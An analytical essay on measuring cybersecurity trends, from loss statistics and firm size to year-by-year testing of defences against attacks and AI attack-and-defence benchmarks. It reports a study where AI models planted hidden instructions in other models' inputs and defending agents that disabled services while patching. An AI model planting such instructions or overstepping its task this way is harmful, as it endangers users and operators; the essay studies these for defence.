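| New browser flaws per million internet users | 0.15 | 0.22 | +47% |
| New browser flaws per billion Google searches | 0.36 | 0.31 | −16% |

Browser security appears to be getting much worse, somewhat worse or slightly better, depending on what the number of flaws is divided by. Jardine prefers to divide by searches, since they reflect how much people use browsers.

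But attackers can use the same flaw against many people. If a browser has ten flaws and its number of users doubles, each user still faces ten flaws, and an attacker can use each flaw against twice as many people. Dividing the number of flaws by the number of users therefore makes software look safer when it isn't. Jardine acknowledges that the number of programs in use would be a better denominator, but nobody knows that number.

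Dividing by users makes more sense for infected computers, because each infection harms a particular person. The number of computers that criminals had hijacked fell from 9.4 million to 1.9 million, and the number per million internet users fell from 6,042 to 650, an 89% drop in a user's risk. This is Jardine's best evidence that the internet was becoming safer. But web-based attacks became more common over the whole period, even per user.

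The growth of the internet can't explain all of the increase in Cyentia's count either. There were 1.56 billion internet users in 2008. Incidents grew 6.5-fold, so for incidents per user to have stayed the same, there would have to have been about 10 billion users in 2024, more than the world's population. Incidents per gigabyte of traffic may well have fallen, but that wouldn't reduce the harm to people whose data criminals stole.

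Scott expects different harms to need different denominators, such as population for fraud against individuals and economic output for ransom payments. Losses as a share of victims' revenue already have such a denominator, and they rose nearly eightfold.

### Rare catastrophes

The security researcher Dan Geer agreed with Jardine that raw counts mislead, but argued in a 2015 column for USENIX, a computing association, that a better denominator isn't enough. To know how dangerous the internet is, one would have to divide what went wrong by everything that could have gone wrong. The number of things that could go wrong grows as systems become more connected, and nobody can count them.

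Geer's other objection is that losses follow a power law, in which the frequency of a loss of size x is proportional to

x^(−α)

The average loss is finite only if α is above 2, and the variance, which measures how widely losses scatter around the average, is finite only if α is above 3. Geer thinks computer security has no well-defined variance, so one future incident could be far larger than anything on record. Under a simple power law, the costliest 1% of incidents account for about 22% of all losses if α is 2.5, and about 66% if it is 2.1. A few years of data can't reliably distinguish these two cases.

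Actual losses are very uneven. In Cyentia's data for 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the average was $14 million. The size of the worst incidents doesn't affect the median, but the average depends heavily on whether one occurred during the period.

Loss statistics leave out catastrophes that were avoided only by luck. On 18 September 2001, a virus called Nimda began spreading rapidly by five different routes, leaving a backdoor in every computer it infected. An older virus made a computer's modem dial 911, the US emergency number, over and over. Emergency calls stayed connected until the operator hung up, so enough infected computers could have blocked the lines. Geer points out that anyone could have sent the older virus through Nimda's backdoors and shut down emergency calls across the country, but nobody did.

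Available lists of cyber catastrophes are short, and their totals depend on which incidents the compilers include. Scott discusses a list of 25 incidents that each cost at least $800 million and averaged $14.8 billion, about $370 billion in all. Its compiler concluded that cyber catastrophes are less of a danger than people often think, partly because natural disasters cost far more. But the list leaves out the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in a software company's updates. One rough estimate put the cost of responding to it at up to $100 billion. Adding $100 billion would raise the list's total by more than a quarter.

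This makes it hard to interpret the one consequence that Healey and Jain found clearly improving, insurance payouts for catastrophic incidents. If a catastrophe happens once every ten years on average, there is a 61% chance of getting through any five years without one. If defenders halved the risk, the chance would rise to 78%. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only slightly more likely if defences have improved, so they are weak evidence of improvement.

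### Large and small organisations

The national trend combines opposite trends for small and very large firms. Since 2008, the chance of an incident in a given year has more than doubled for firms with revenue below $100 million. It has fallen for firms above $100 billion, by half according to the summary of Cyentia's report and by a third according to its main text. The largest firms still face greater risk, about 3.5 times the median, compared with 0.6 times for firms with revenue under $10 million.

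Cyentia calculated these probabilities only for firms that already had an incident in its database, because nobody knows how many firms exist worldwide. The results therefore overstate the risk to an ordinary firm, probably by the largest margin for small firms, since most of them have never had a recorded incident.

Small firms lose less money than large ones, but a larger share of their revenue. The median loss is $357,000 for firms with revenue below $100 million and $2.2 million for those above $10 billion. These losses equal 3.6% of annual revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million and about 0.01% for one that takes in $20 billion.

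Insurance claims show a similar contrast. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from incidents between 2020 and 2024. Firms with revenue under $2 billion made 98% of the claims, but the other 2% accounted for more than half of the costs (Carrier Management, 2025). Only 0.7% of the smaller firms' claims reached $5 million, compared with 24% of the larger firms' claims. The number of claims alone doesn't show which group is more likely to suffer an attack, because there are far more small firms.

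Small firms might soon face much greater danger. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many badly defended organisations, which they call "trailing-edge organizations", have escaped attack so far only because there were too few skilled criminals to target them all. In a British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Murphy and Stone think many such firms reasonably bet that nobody would bother to attack them.

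The bet worked because attacks needed people. Someone had to choose a target, get in and find their way around an unfamiliar network, and people with those skills could often earn a good living legally. The risk of arrest deterred others. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes 40 hours of work worth $50 an hour and succeeds one time in ten. It is profitable only if a success brings in more than $20,000. If AI agents do most of the work for $50 and leave 4 hours for a person, the attack costs $250 and is profitable if a success brings in more than $2,500. Each criminal can also make ten times as many attempts, so firms that were already worth robbing are also more likely to be attacked.

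Murphy and Stone expect AI to give these organisations only limited help with defence, because firms that don't install patches now won't quickly adopt new tools. They predict that many will invest more only after suffering serious damage.

The rise in small firms' risk up to 2024 isn't evidence for this prediction, because it happened before AI agents could find and prove flaws without human help. Something else must have caused most of it. Criminals had other ways to save labour, such as renting ready-made ransomware.

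The best evidence is the print-server campaign of August 2026, which one person ran with AI agents. Half of its victims were schools, the kind of organisation Murphy and Stone had in mind. It shows that such attacks are now possible, but one campaign can't show how common they are. Estimates of how often attackers use AI range from 8% of incidents (Rapid7) to one in four malicious breaches (IBM, 2026). IBM's sample of 602 organisations includes only those that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, so it can't show whether criminals are reaching organisations they used to ignore.

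The long-run figures by organisation size stop at 2024. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses insurance data up to October 2025, but that is still before the 2026 models. If Murphy and Stone are right, incidents should have grown faster among small organisations than among large ones since then. Checking this would require following the same organisations of each size through 2025 and 2026.

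### What vendors' figures can support

Scott collected estimates of what cybercrime cost in 2022:

| Who gave the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | Reported losses from cyber incidents | about $5 billion |
| FBI | Losses reported in the United States | $10.3 billion |
| Comparitech | World | $42.8 billion |
| Cybersecurity Ventures | World | $6.9 trillion |
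| Statista | World | $7.1 trillion |
| Anne Neuberger, then a US national security official | World | $8.4 trillion |

The highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest, partly because the estimates cover different things, and few of their publishers fully explain their methods. Scott also quotes researchers who had warned readers not to add up the figures in one of their tables. Journalists did so anyway, and the largest figure was for British income tax evasion.

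Surveys avoid some of these problems because they ask people about losses they may never have reported. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026) scales up a British government survey of businesses and a US survey of individuals, and estimates direct losses of about $200 billion a year for individuals and about the same for businesses, including the cost of responding. It leaves out harder-to-measure losses, such as stolen designs. Its weak step is applying British and American rates to the whole world.

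Companies that sell security products have reasons to publish figures that are alarming or that make their products look good. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at a record $4.99 million, up 12% in a year, and credits extensive use of AI and automation with savings of $1.93 million. IBM sells such tools. The companies that use them extensively probably also have bigger security teams and better backups, so some of the savings may not come from AI.

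Healey told Schneier that trends matter more than specific figures, which is reasonable if the bias in the figures stays constant. If a vendor always records incidents at twice the average company's rate, its trend is still right. But the trend can mislead if the mix of customers changes. Suppose 10% of a vendor's large customers and 2% of its small ones have an incident each year. If small firms grow from 20% of its customers to 60%, the overall rate falls from 8.4% to 5.2%, although no customer is any safer. TrendAI's *Cyber Risk Report* (2026) warns that its figures describe the company's own customers, who aren't a representative sample, and offers them only as a rough guide to direction. Even the direction is reliable only if the mix is stable. A vendor could check whether a changing mix has affected its trend by publishing the trend for customers who stayed throughout.

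Agreement among vendors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because vendors can only record intrusions that somebody notices. If intruders got better at hiding, every vendor would record fewer incidents. The SolarWinds intruders may have had access for nine months before anyone discovered them.

Official reports have gaps too. When Scott checked, US companies had filed nearly 200 incident reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, and seven of them estimated the cost. Scott proposes requiring companies to update their reports with an estimate and how they reached it, and having one federal office collect the results. This would give a steadier measure of harm than any vendor can, but would miss thefts that victims never discover.

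## Testing each year's defences against each year's attacks

National statistics can't separate better defence from weaker attacks, because both sides change from year to year. A single organisation can separate them if it stores its 2024 defence and a sample of the 2024 attacks. It can later test old defences against new attacks and new defences against old ones, and see how much each side has changed. Researchers who simulate evolution developed this kind of test in the 1990s, and biologists run it on living organisms.

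### Pursuers and evaders

Cliff and Miller (1995), in *Tracking the Red Queen*, simulated a population of pursuers and a population of evaders that evolved against each other. Over 700 generations the evaders' scores fell and then stayed flat, even though there was real progress. The scores did not reflect this progress because each evader faced only the pursuers of its own generation.

Cliff and Miller's remedy was to match individuals with past opponents, a procedure Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) explain in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*. After the simulation, the researcher plays the best individual of each generation against the best opponent of its own generation and of every earlier one. For example, the best pursuer of generation 5 meets the best evaders of generations 0 to 5. Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. If the shading changes smoothly, with older opponents suffering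 heavier defeats, the population has progressed continually. If the grid has diagonal stripes, the population beats its recent opponents but loses to some older ones, and the two sides are cycling through the same strategies.

Simione and Nolfi filled in a larger grid for their predator and prey robots, with future opponents as well as past ones. Predators of generation 150,000 scored about 0.25 against prey of the same generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Prey of generation 150,000 scored about 0.75 against current predators and 0.9 against those from generation 10,000. Both populations had improved a lot, but each one's progress had mostly hidden the other's. With a simpler algorithm, which didn't check whether a change that worked against some opponents also worked against others, neither population got better at beating its old opponents in 150,000 generations.

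### Catch rates in a grid

Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, call such a grid a *generation table*. Its rows are the successive generations of one population and its columns those of the other. In security, the rows can be each year's defence and the columns each year's attacks. The percentages in this made-up example are catch rates.

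| | 2024 attacks | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 defence | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 2025 defence | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| 2026 defence | 97% | 95% | 90% |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right pairs each defence with the attacks of its own year. The catch rate along it stays at 90%, so the gap between the two sides hasn't changed, provided that neither side's spending has. Bader-Natal and Pollack point out that two cells are comparable only if one side is the same in both. Reading down the last column keeps the attacks the same, and the catch rate rises from 50% to 70% to 90% as the defence improves. Reading along the top row keeps the defence the same, and the rate falls from 90% to 70% to 50% as the attacks improve. Both sides have therefore made great progress that doesn't show on the diagonal.

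The table also shows what happens when only one side updates. A company that keeps its 2025 defence through 2026 catches 70% of attacks instead of the 90% it would catch with the 2026 defence, so three times as many get through. Attackers who reuse their 2025 methods against the 2026 defence succeed 5% of the time, half as often as with new methods.

It is harder to say how much the defence improved in a given year. Between 2024 and 2025 it gained 5 points against the 2024 attacks and 20 points against those of 2025 and 2026. Points are a poor unit near 100%, so it helps to count the attacks caught for each one missed:

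| Attacks of | Caught per miss, 2024 defence | Caught per miss, 2025 defence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9 | 19 | 2.1 times |
| 2025 | 2.3 | 9 | 3.9 times |
| 2026 | 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 times |

The improvement is largest against the attacks of 2025. It would be the same in every row if one number could describe a defence's strength, as in Hirshleifer's ratio form. Part of the 2025 gain therefore came from fitting the defence to the attacks engineers were seeing at the time, and didn't carry over to other years.

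A company that tests each new version of its defences on an archive of 2024 attacks fills in only the first column, where its score climbs from 90% to 97%. A company that records only its current catch rate fills in only the diagonal. To fill in the rest, a company has to keep working copies of its old defences, including their settings and block lists, as well as old attacks.

Many published grids contain only the best individual of each generation. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that results then depend on how the researcher defines "best", and that such grids can miss failures in the rest of the population. They test every member of one population against every member of the other and average the results. The equivalent in security is to test a broad sample of each year's attacks, not only the famous ones. The number of tests is

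years² × defences per year × attacks per year

With ten years, one defence a year and 10,000 attacks a year, testing every defence against every attack takes 1 million tests, or 250,000 if the company uses only every second year. This is cheap for a filter that scans files, but it would be very expensive if each test needed a person to attack a copy of a company's network.

If every defence catches all the 2024 attacks, the 2024 column can't be used to rank the defences. Researchers call the equivalent problem in simulations disengagement. Miconi and Channon avoided it in *The Strikes-Out Algorithm* by giving graded scores instead of wins and losses, and by comparing how two members of one population did against the same opponent. A security team could likewise record how far each attack got before the defence stopped it.

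### Frozen bacteria and buried eggs

Biologists call their version a *time-shift experiment*. They store hosts and parasites from several dates, then revive them and test parasites from one date on hosts from another. Testing across dates is necessary because, if the two species keep adapting to each other, pairs from the same date will show much the same infection rate every time. Each adaptation offsets the last (Koskella and Parr, 2015, *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*).

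Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, illustrate two especially informative patterns with two experiments. In the first, bacteria and a virus that infects them evolved together in the laboratory. Viruses from about 14 bacterial generations earlier infected the bacteria less well than viruses from the same time as the bacteria, and viruses from about 14 generations later infected them better. A steady rise in infection from past to future viruses is characteristic of an arms race, in which both sides accumulate improvements.

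The other experiment used water fleas and a bacterial parasite, both of which had lain dormant in layers of pond mud covering about 30 years. The parasites were best at infecting fleas from their own time and did worse on fleas from earlier and later layers. In an arms race, the older fleas should have been the easiest to infect. A peak or trough in infection at matching dates indicates cycling, in which types of host and parasite become common, then rare, then common again.

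Papkou, Schalkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, show that a test against a fixed opponent can miss a lot. They let worms and a bacterium that kills them evolve together for 23 worm generations, and froze samples along the way. Other worms evolved against bacteria from an unchanging stock. When the researchers tested both groups of worms against the original bacteria, they found no significant difference. The difference appeared when they tested worms from rounds 1, 10 and 23 against bacteria from each of those rounds. As worms in large populations evolved, they laid more eggs when exposed to bacteria from round 1 but fewer when exposed to bacteria from round 10. The large populations showed signs of cycling, but populations of 100 worms showed no consistent pattern.

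The two sides can also follow different patterns. Koskella and Parr took 768 samples of bacteria from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees in September and exposed them to viruses collected in June, July, August and September. The bacteria resisted viruses from earlier months better than current ones, regardless of how much earlier the viruses were collected or whether they came from the same tree, which looks like an arms race. But in an earlier study on horse chestnuts, the viruses did best on bacteria from the recent past and worse on bacteria from further back, which looks more like cycling. In security, too, defenders might accumulate improvements while attackers rotate through a few methods, so it helps to read a table both by row and by column.

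Arms races may not last. In Råberg, Alacid and colleagues (2014), in *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution*, a short review of time-shift experiments finds mostly arms races between bacteria and viruses in the laboratory and mostly cycling in water fleas, snails and wild plants. The laboratory results may come from short experiments in rich food, where resistance costs little. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* found that one such race slowed down and turned into fluctuation, and attributes this to the rising cost of being good against everything. A spam filter that remembers every old trick has a similar cost, since each extra rule blocks some legitimate mail. (Råberg and colleagues use "Red Queen" for cycling only, whereas Van Valen's phrase covers arms races as well.)

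### When old tricks return

Suppose spammers alternate between two methods, as they did in Dalvi and colleagues' game, and the defender retrains the filter every year on that year's mail alone. The generation table might then look like this:

| | 2024 attacks | 2025 attacks | 2026 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 defence | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| 2025 defence | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 2026 defence | 90% | 60% | 90% |

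The diagonal is the same as in the first table, but neither side has made any progress, since the 2026 defence and attacks are no better than those of 2024. Here the company should bring back the 2025 filter and run it beside the current one. Together they would catch at least 90% of either kind of spam, though if each wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate mail, the pair will block up to 2%. In the first table, adding the older defences would probably gain little, because the 2026 defence already beats them on every year's attacks.

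A company that tested only its 2024 and 2026 versions would miss the cycle, since all four of those cells are 90%. Testing only some of the dates is common because full grids take many tests. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, tested only every tenth of 500 generations, which cut the number of matches by 99%, and they argue that this loses only short-term detail. That is reasonable for studying long trends, but a cycle that repeated every ten generations would look like no change.

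A short record can mislead in a different way, by making a cycle look like an arms race. In the simplest model in Gandon and colleagues, there are two types of host and two of parasite, and each parasite infects only the matching host. The hosts' mix swings back and forth, and the parasites' mix follows some time later. If the swings are as large as possible, the average chance of infection is

½ + ¼ cos(2π(D − L) / T)

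where T is the length of a cycle, L is how far the parasites lag behind the hosts, and D is how much later the parasites date from than the hosts. Suppose a cycle takes eight years and the parasites lag by two:

| Parasites' date compared with hosts' | Chance of infection |
|---|---|
| 2 years earlier | 25% |
| 1 year earlier | 32% |
| Same year | 50% |
| 1 year later | 68% |
| 2 years later | 75% |
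| 4 years later | 50% |
| 6 years later | 25% |

The cycle is visible only in the last two rows. Anyone with samples no more than two years apart would see a steady rise and conclude that this was an arms race. Few organisations can have a longer record of attacks made with anything like the current AI tools, because those tools have changed a great deal in two years.

The formula also explains why the parasites' success peaks at matching dates in some cycles and is lowest there in others. Parasites that follow their hosts closely do nearly their best against the hosts of their own time, while parasites that lag by half a cycle do their worst. In the two-method table, the catch rate is highest at matching dates, so spammers do worst against the current filter and the defender reacts faster than they do.

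Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 published grids of this kind. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. None had the regular stripes that cycling is supposed to produce. Using simulated games of rock–paper–scissors, they showed that irregular cycles and random drift can both produce tartan, which researchers had sometimes taken as evidence of cycling. They advise supplementing the grid with information about the particular contest. In one simulation they marked each generation in which one side's best player mostly chose paper or the other's mostly chose rock, and found that the same sequence recurred about every 40 generations. A security team can do the same by labelling each attack with its method, as Microsoft's engineers did when they tracked the share of spam that used each trick.

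### Better against whom

Thomas Miconi, who wrote both papers with Channon, distinguishes three kinds of progress. *Local progress* means doing better than one's predecessors against current opponents. *Historical progress* means doing better than they did against the opponents of the past, and *global progress* means doing better against all possible opponents. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) describes how to measure each in a simulation, and the tests have counterparts in security:

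| Kind of progress | Test in a simulation | Test for a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Play against opponents from the latest generations | Run the old and new filters on this month's spam |
| Historical | Play against opponents from all earlier generations | Run both on spam from every past year |
| Global | Play against opponents that evolved in a separate run of the experiment | Run both on spam that other companies received, or that hired testers wrote without seeing the training data |

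Defenders want global progress, but it is the only one of the three that nobody can measure fully, because nobody has a list of all possible attacks. Opponents from a separate run give some indication of it, because they are a sample of strategies that the player never trained against. Future opponents do too, but only once they exist.

Local progress doesn't guarantee either of the others, because strategies can beat each other in a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, as in rock–paper–scissors. If one side's opponent plays C, that side switches to B and wins. The opponent then switches to A, the first side to C, and the opponent to B. Every switch is local progress, but after enough of them both sides are playing what they played at the start. None of the three strategies is best, so a single ranking of them would be meaningless.

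*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2004) gives an example of how a player loses an old skill. A robot has learned to dodge a collision by going left. Its opponent starts moving left too, so the robot evolves to go right instead. When the opponent later moves right, the robot crashes, because the new habit has replaced the old one. If it had learned to go right while keeping the ability to go left, it would have been safe. A filter that engineers retrain from scratch on recent mail can lose its ability to stop older attacks in the same way.

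Training against an archive of old opponents prevents this kind of forgetting, but it can weaken preparation for current ones. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predator and prey robots with and without such an archive. Those with the archive were better at beating their own ancestors, but in some settings they lost to robots that had evolved without it. Miconi and Channon explain that as the archive grows, current opponents make up a smaller share of the training. If a robot picks its opponents at random from 1,000 past champions, it will rarely meet the latest one. A security team that judges itself on an ever-larger collection of old attacks could similarly pay too little attention to current ones.

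Later results are more favourable to archives. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* compared four methods, three of which used archives, and all four produced global progress in the long run. The best was the one without an archive, which Simione and Nolfi had designed. It trains each robot on some opponents, tests it on others, and discards changes that help against the first group but not overall. Engineers could apply the same rule to a filter by holding back some of the year's attacks and releasing an update only if it also does better on those.

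### Malware detectors in order of time

Security researchers have mostly filled in single rows of the generation table. They train a detector on material up to some date, freeze it, and test it on later material. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) established this method for malware, using Android apps. Published detectors had scored as high as 0.99 out of 1, but many researchers had mixed apps of all dates before splitting them into training and test sets. A detector could then be trained on malware from 2016 and tested on malware from 2014, which is impossible in real use.

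*TESSERACT* sets three conditions for a fair test. All the training apps must be older than all the test apps, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same period, and the share of malicious apps in the test must be realistic. When its researchers applied these conditions to three detectors and 129,000 apps, they confirmed that earlier scores had been inflated. They also proposed a single number to summarise how well a detector lasts. If f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(N) are its scores in successive test periods, the number is the average of

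(f(k) + f(k+1)) / 2

over all neighbouring periods. For the 2024 defence in the first generation table, which scored 90%, 70% and 50%, it is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%.

More recent collections cover longer periods and harder cases. *LAMDA* (2025) contains more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, so researchers can track a frozen detector's decline over a decade. *EMBER2024* (2025) contains 3.2 million files of six types, including a separate set of malicious files that antivirus products at first missed. Outside malware, researchers have used the same kind of test to measure the decline of deepfake detectors on new material and of frozen fraud models on later payments.

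A single row measures how much performance a defender loses by leaving a detector unchanged, but few defenders do that for years. To find out whether defenders are keeping up, researchers also need the diagonal, which they get by retraining the detector at each date and testing it on the attacks that came next. Retraining doesn't always help much, as *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* found for fraud models.

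### Where stored attacks mislead

An archive contains only the attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose 1,000 attacks reach a company in 2024 and its defence catches 900. Investigators later discover 20 of the 100 that got through. The archive then holds 920 attacks, so the defence's catch rate appears to be about 98% when it was really 90%. The error is largest for the attacks that matter most, the ones that stay hidden. *EMBER2024* reduces this error by including files that were initially missed, but it can't include files that are still undetected.

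Old attacks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. A stored piece of malware may do nothing because its owner has shut down the server that controlled it, or because the flaw it exploits no longer exists on the test machine. Biologists have to check for the same problem. Papkou and colleagues dropped one pair of worms and bacteria because they couldn't revive it, and another because the bacteria had lost their ability to kill. Koskella and Parr checked that the early-season samples didn't have too few viruses, which would have made the September bacteria look more resistant than they were. Security researchers can do a similar check by first running every stored attack on an unprotected machine and counting only those that still work.

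Past attacks are also not a random sample of future ones. In the first generation table, a year's delay lowered the catch rate by 20 percentage points twice in a row. At that rate, the 2026 defence would catch 70% of the attacks of 2027. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only two observations and attackers don't improve at a steady rate. If a much more capable open-weight model came out in early 2027, the drop could be far larger.

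The most serious limit is that recorded attacks don't adapt. The attackers of 2024 wrote their messages to get past the 2024 defence, and would have written different ones if they had faced the 2026 defence. The 2026 defence's 97% against the old messages therefore overstates how well it would do against the people who sent them. The 2026 attackers' messages got past the 2024 defence half the time, even though they were written to get past the 2026 defence. An attacker who knew that a company still used the 2024 defence could probably do better.

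Attackers can also keep archives. If they can choose among all the methods so far, the relevant figure is the lowest catch rate in the defence's row. For the 2026 defence, this is 90% in the first table and 60% in the second, although the diagonals are identical. The lowest rate is still only an upper limit on how well the defence will hold, because attackers can invent something new. To find out what they would invent, we need a live contest in which the attacker can see the defence and respond to it.

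## Evaluations that score attack and defence together

Most published scores for AI in security measure only attack or only defence, in tests where the other side does not respond. A hacking test counts how many tasks a model completes against software that no one is defending, and a defence's block rate often comes from replaying a fixed set of attacks.

EVMbench scores AI agents on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws in smart contracts. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit tasks, in which an agent has to drain the money from a contract. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. Attackers' tools had clearly improved. But a contract's owner could run the same model before putting any money in, so we can't tell from the exploit score whether thieves had gained on owners.

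The block rate reported for a model depends on how many tries attackers get. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three leading AI models attack and defend in 21 simulated office tasks, such as answering support tickets or scoring suppliers. The attacking model planted false claims or hidden instructions in the material that the defending model had to read. Attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of battles on the first try. With 15 tries, they succeeded in 7.9% of battles against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

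Most of the difference came from learning from earlier attempts. On three of the tasks, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles. An attacker that also had 15 tries but couldn't see that history won none of 36.

Tests of new models before release have concentrated on attack. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *BountyBench* that Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, was the only open-source security benchmark in the British and American AI institutes' joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Some of the 2026 estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones use cyber tests by the UK AI Security Institute. These estimates compare models with one another, so they help to date attackers' progress but do not measure whether defenders kept up. EVMbench is an exception among the laboratories' own tests because it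 also scores finding and fixing flaws.

### AI teams that attack and defend at once

In an attack-and-defence competition, each team gets a copy of the same flawed computer and has to protect it while breaking into the other team's. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such matches of 15 minutes each between AI teams on Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full control of its own machine, while the attacker started with only the other machine's network address.

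| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded | Share of 46 teams |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker breaks in | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| The defender patches a flaw and all services stay up | 11 | 23.9% |
| The same, and nobody breaks in | 7 | 15.2% |
| All services stay up and nobody breaks in, patch or no patch | 18 | 39.1% |

Defenders succeeded 54.3% of the time and attackers 28.3%. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote logins, and took a service offline. When success requires the services to stay up, the defenders' rate drops to 23.9% and the difference is no longer statistically significant.

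The 46 teams were too few to tell whether attack and defence were equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from attackers being 22 percentage points ahead to defenders being 14 points ahead.

The last row of the table, a recount from the published match results, gives a different impression again. In 11 of the 18 cases, the defender had patched nothing and the attacker failed. Balassone and colleagues had reason to leave those cases out because they wanted to measure the defender's skill, but the machine's owner would count them as successes.

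The break-in rate is the most useful figure, because it comes from current attackers facing current defenders with known resources. It measures the gap under these particular conditions, which differ from those of a real network in ways that help each side:

- Fifteen minutes is too short for a long attack. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.
- The defenders knew that their machine was flawed and that an attack was coming. They needed nobody's approval to change it.
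- Real defenders usually have months to prepare, and they can watch for intruders across a whole network.
- Real attackers can give up on a difficult target and try thousands of others.

People also had to step in when agents got stuck, and all the machines ran Linux. Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the study, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software. Hack The Box closed this type of match in June 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there with newer models.

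### The same software for attackers and repairers

It is easier to give attackers and repairers the same software separately and score each. BountyBench does this with 25 real systems containing 40 flaws, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. It sets three tasks for each flaw. In the first, the agent has to find a flaw and prove it with a working exploit. In the second, it gets a description of the flaw and has to exploit it. In the third, it gets the description and has to fix the flaw without breaking the software. These were the results for three of the eight agents, with up to three attempts at each task:

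| Agent | Find and prove | Exploit a described flaw | Fix a described flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex CLI with the o3 model | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| The researchers' own agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The last two agents ran essentially the same model with different tools. Claude Code was much better at fixing than at exploiting, while the researchers' simpler agent was slightly better at exploiting than at fixing. So the balance between attack and defence depends on the tools as well as the model.

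EVMbench has the opposite pattern. The best agent exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, while another agent had the best detection rate, 45.6%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's exploit figure of 71.0% comes from a slightly different version of the benchmark. The exploit and patch tasks use smaller subsets of the flaws than the detection task, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*, so the three rates don't cover the same flaws. The smart contract auditor OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four flaws rated high-severity in the benchmark can't be exploited in practice.

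The models may also have seen the answers in training, since most of EVMbench's flaws come from public audits. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws, but no agent completed a theft in 110 attempts. Their test was also stricter than EVMbench in other ways, so memorisation may explain only part of the drop. They ran it in March 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

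Most newer benchmarks test one side only. Among those that *CWE-bench* (2026) cites, ExploitGym and ExploitBench test attack, and PatchEval and PatchBench test repair. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested both on 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory:

| System | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |
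| GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |

GPT-5.5 repaired three more flaws than the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex, but it exploited 40 more. A company that tracked only repair scores would have recorded slight progress and missed the much larger improvement in attack.

### Why the scores are not on one scale

The size of the gap between the repair score and the attack score, and sometimes its direction, depends on how strict each test is, so the gap is not a reliable measure of the defenders' lead.

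Repair tests are often lenient. A typical one checks that the known exploit fails against the patched program. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks on one such benchmark, but warns that agents may have memorised the developers' fixes and that a patch can stop one exploit without removing the flaw. Heldt and colleagues tried further exploits once the first had stopped working, and another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 checks (18%).

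Heldt and colleagues also let attackers read the defender's patch and respond to it, using five programs whose flaws had no public description or fix. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. That overstates how often they got past a working patch, because the attacker also won if the patch broke the program. Each round also continued from the last, so the rounds were not independent. Still, the defenders' result is far below the 85% that GPT-5.5 scored on the simpler repair test.

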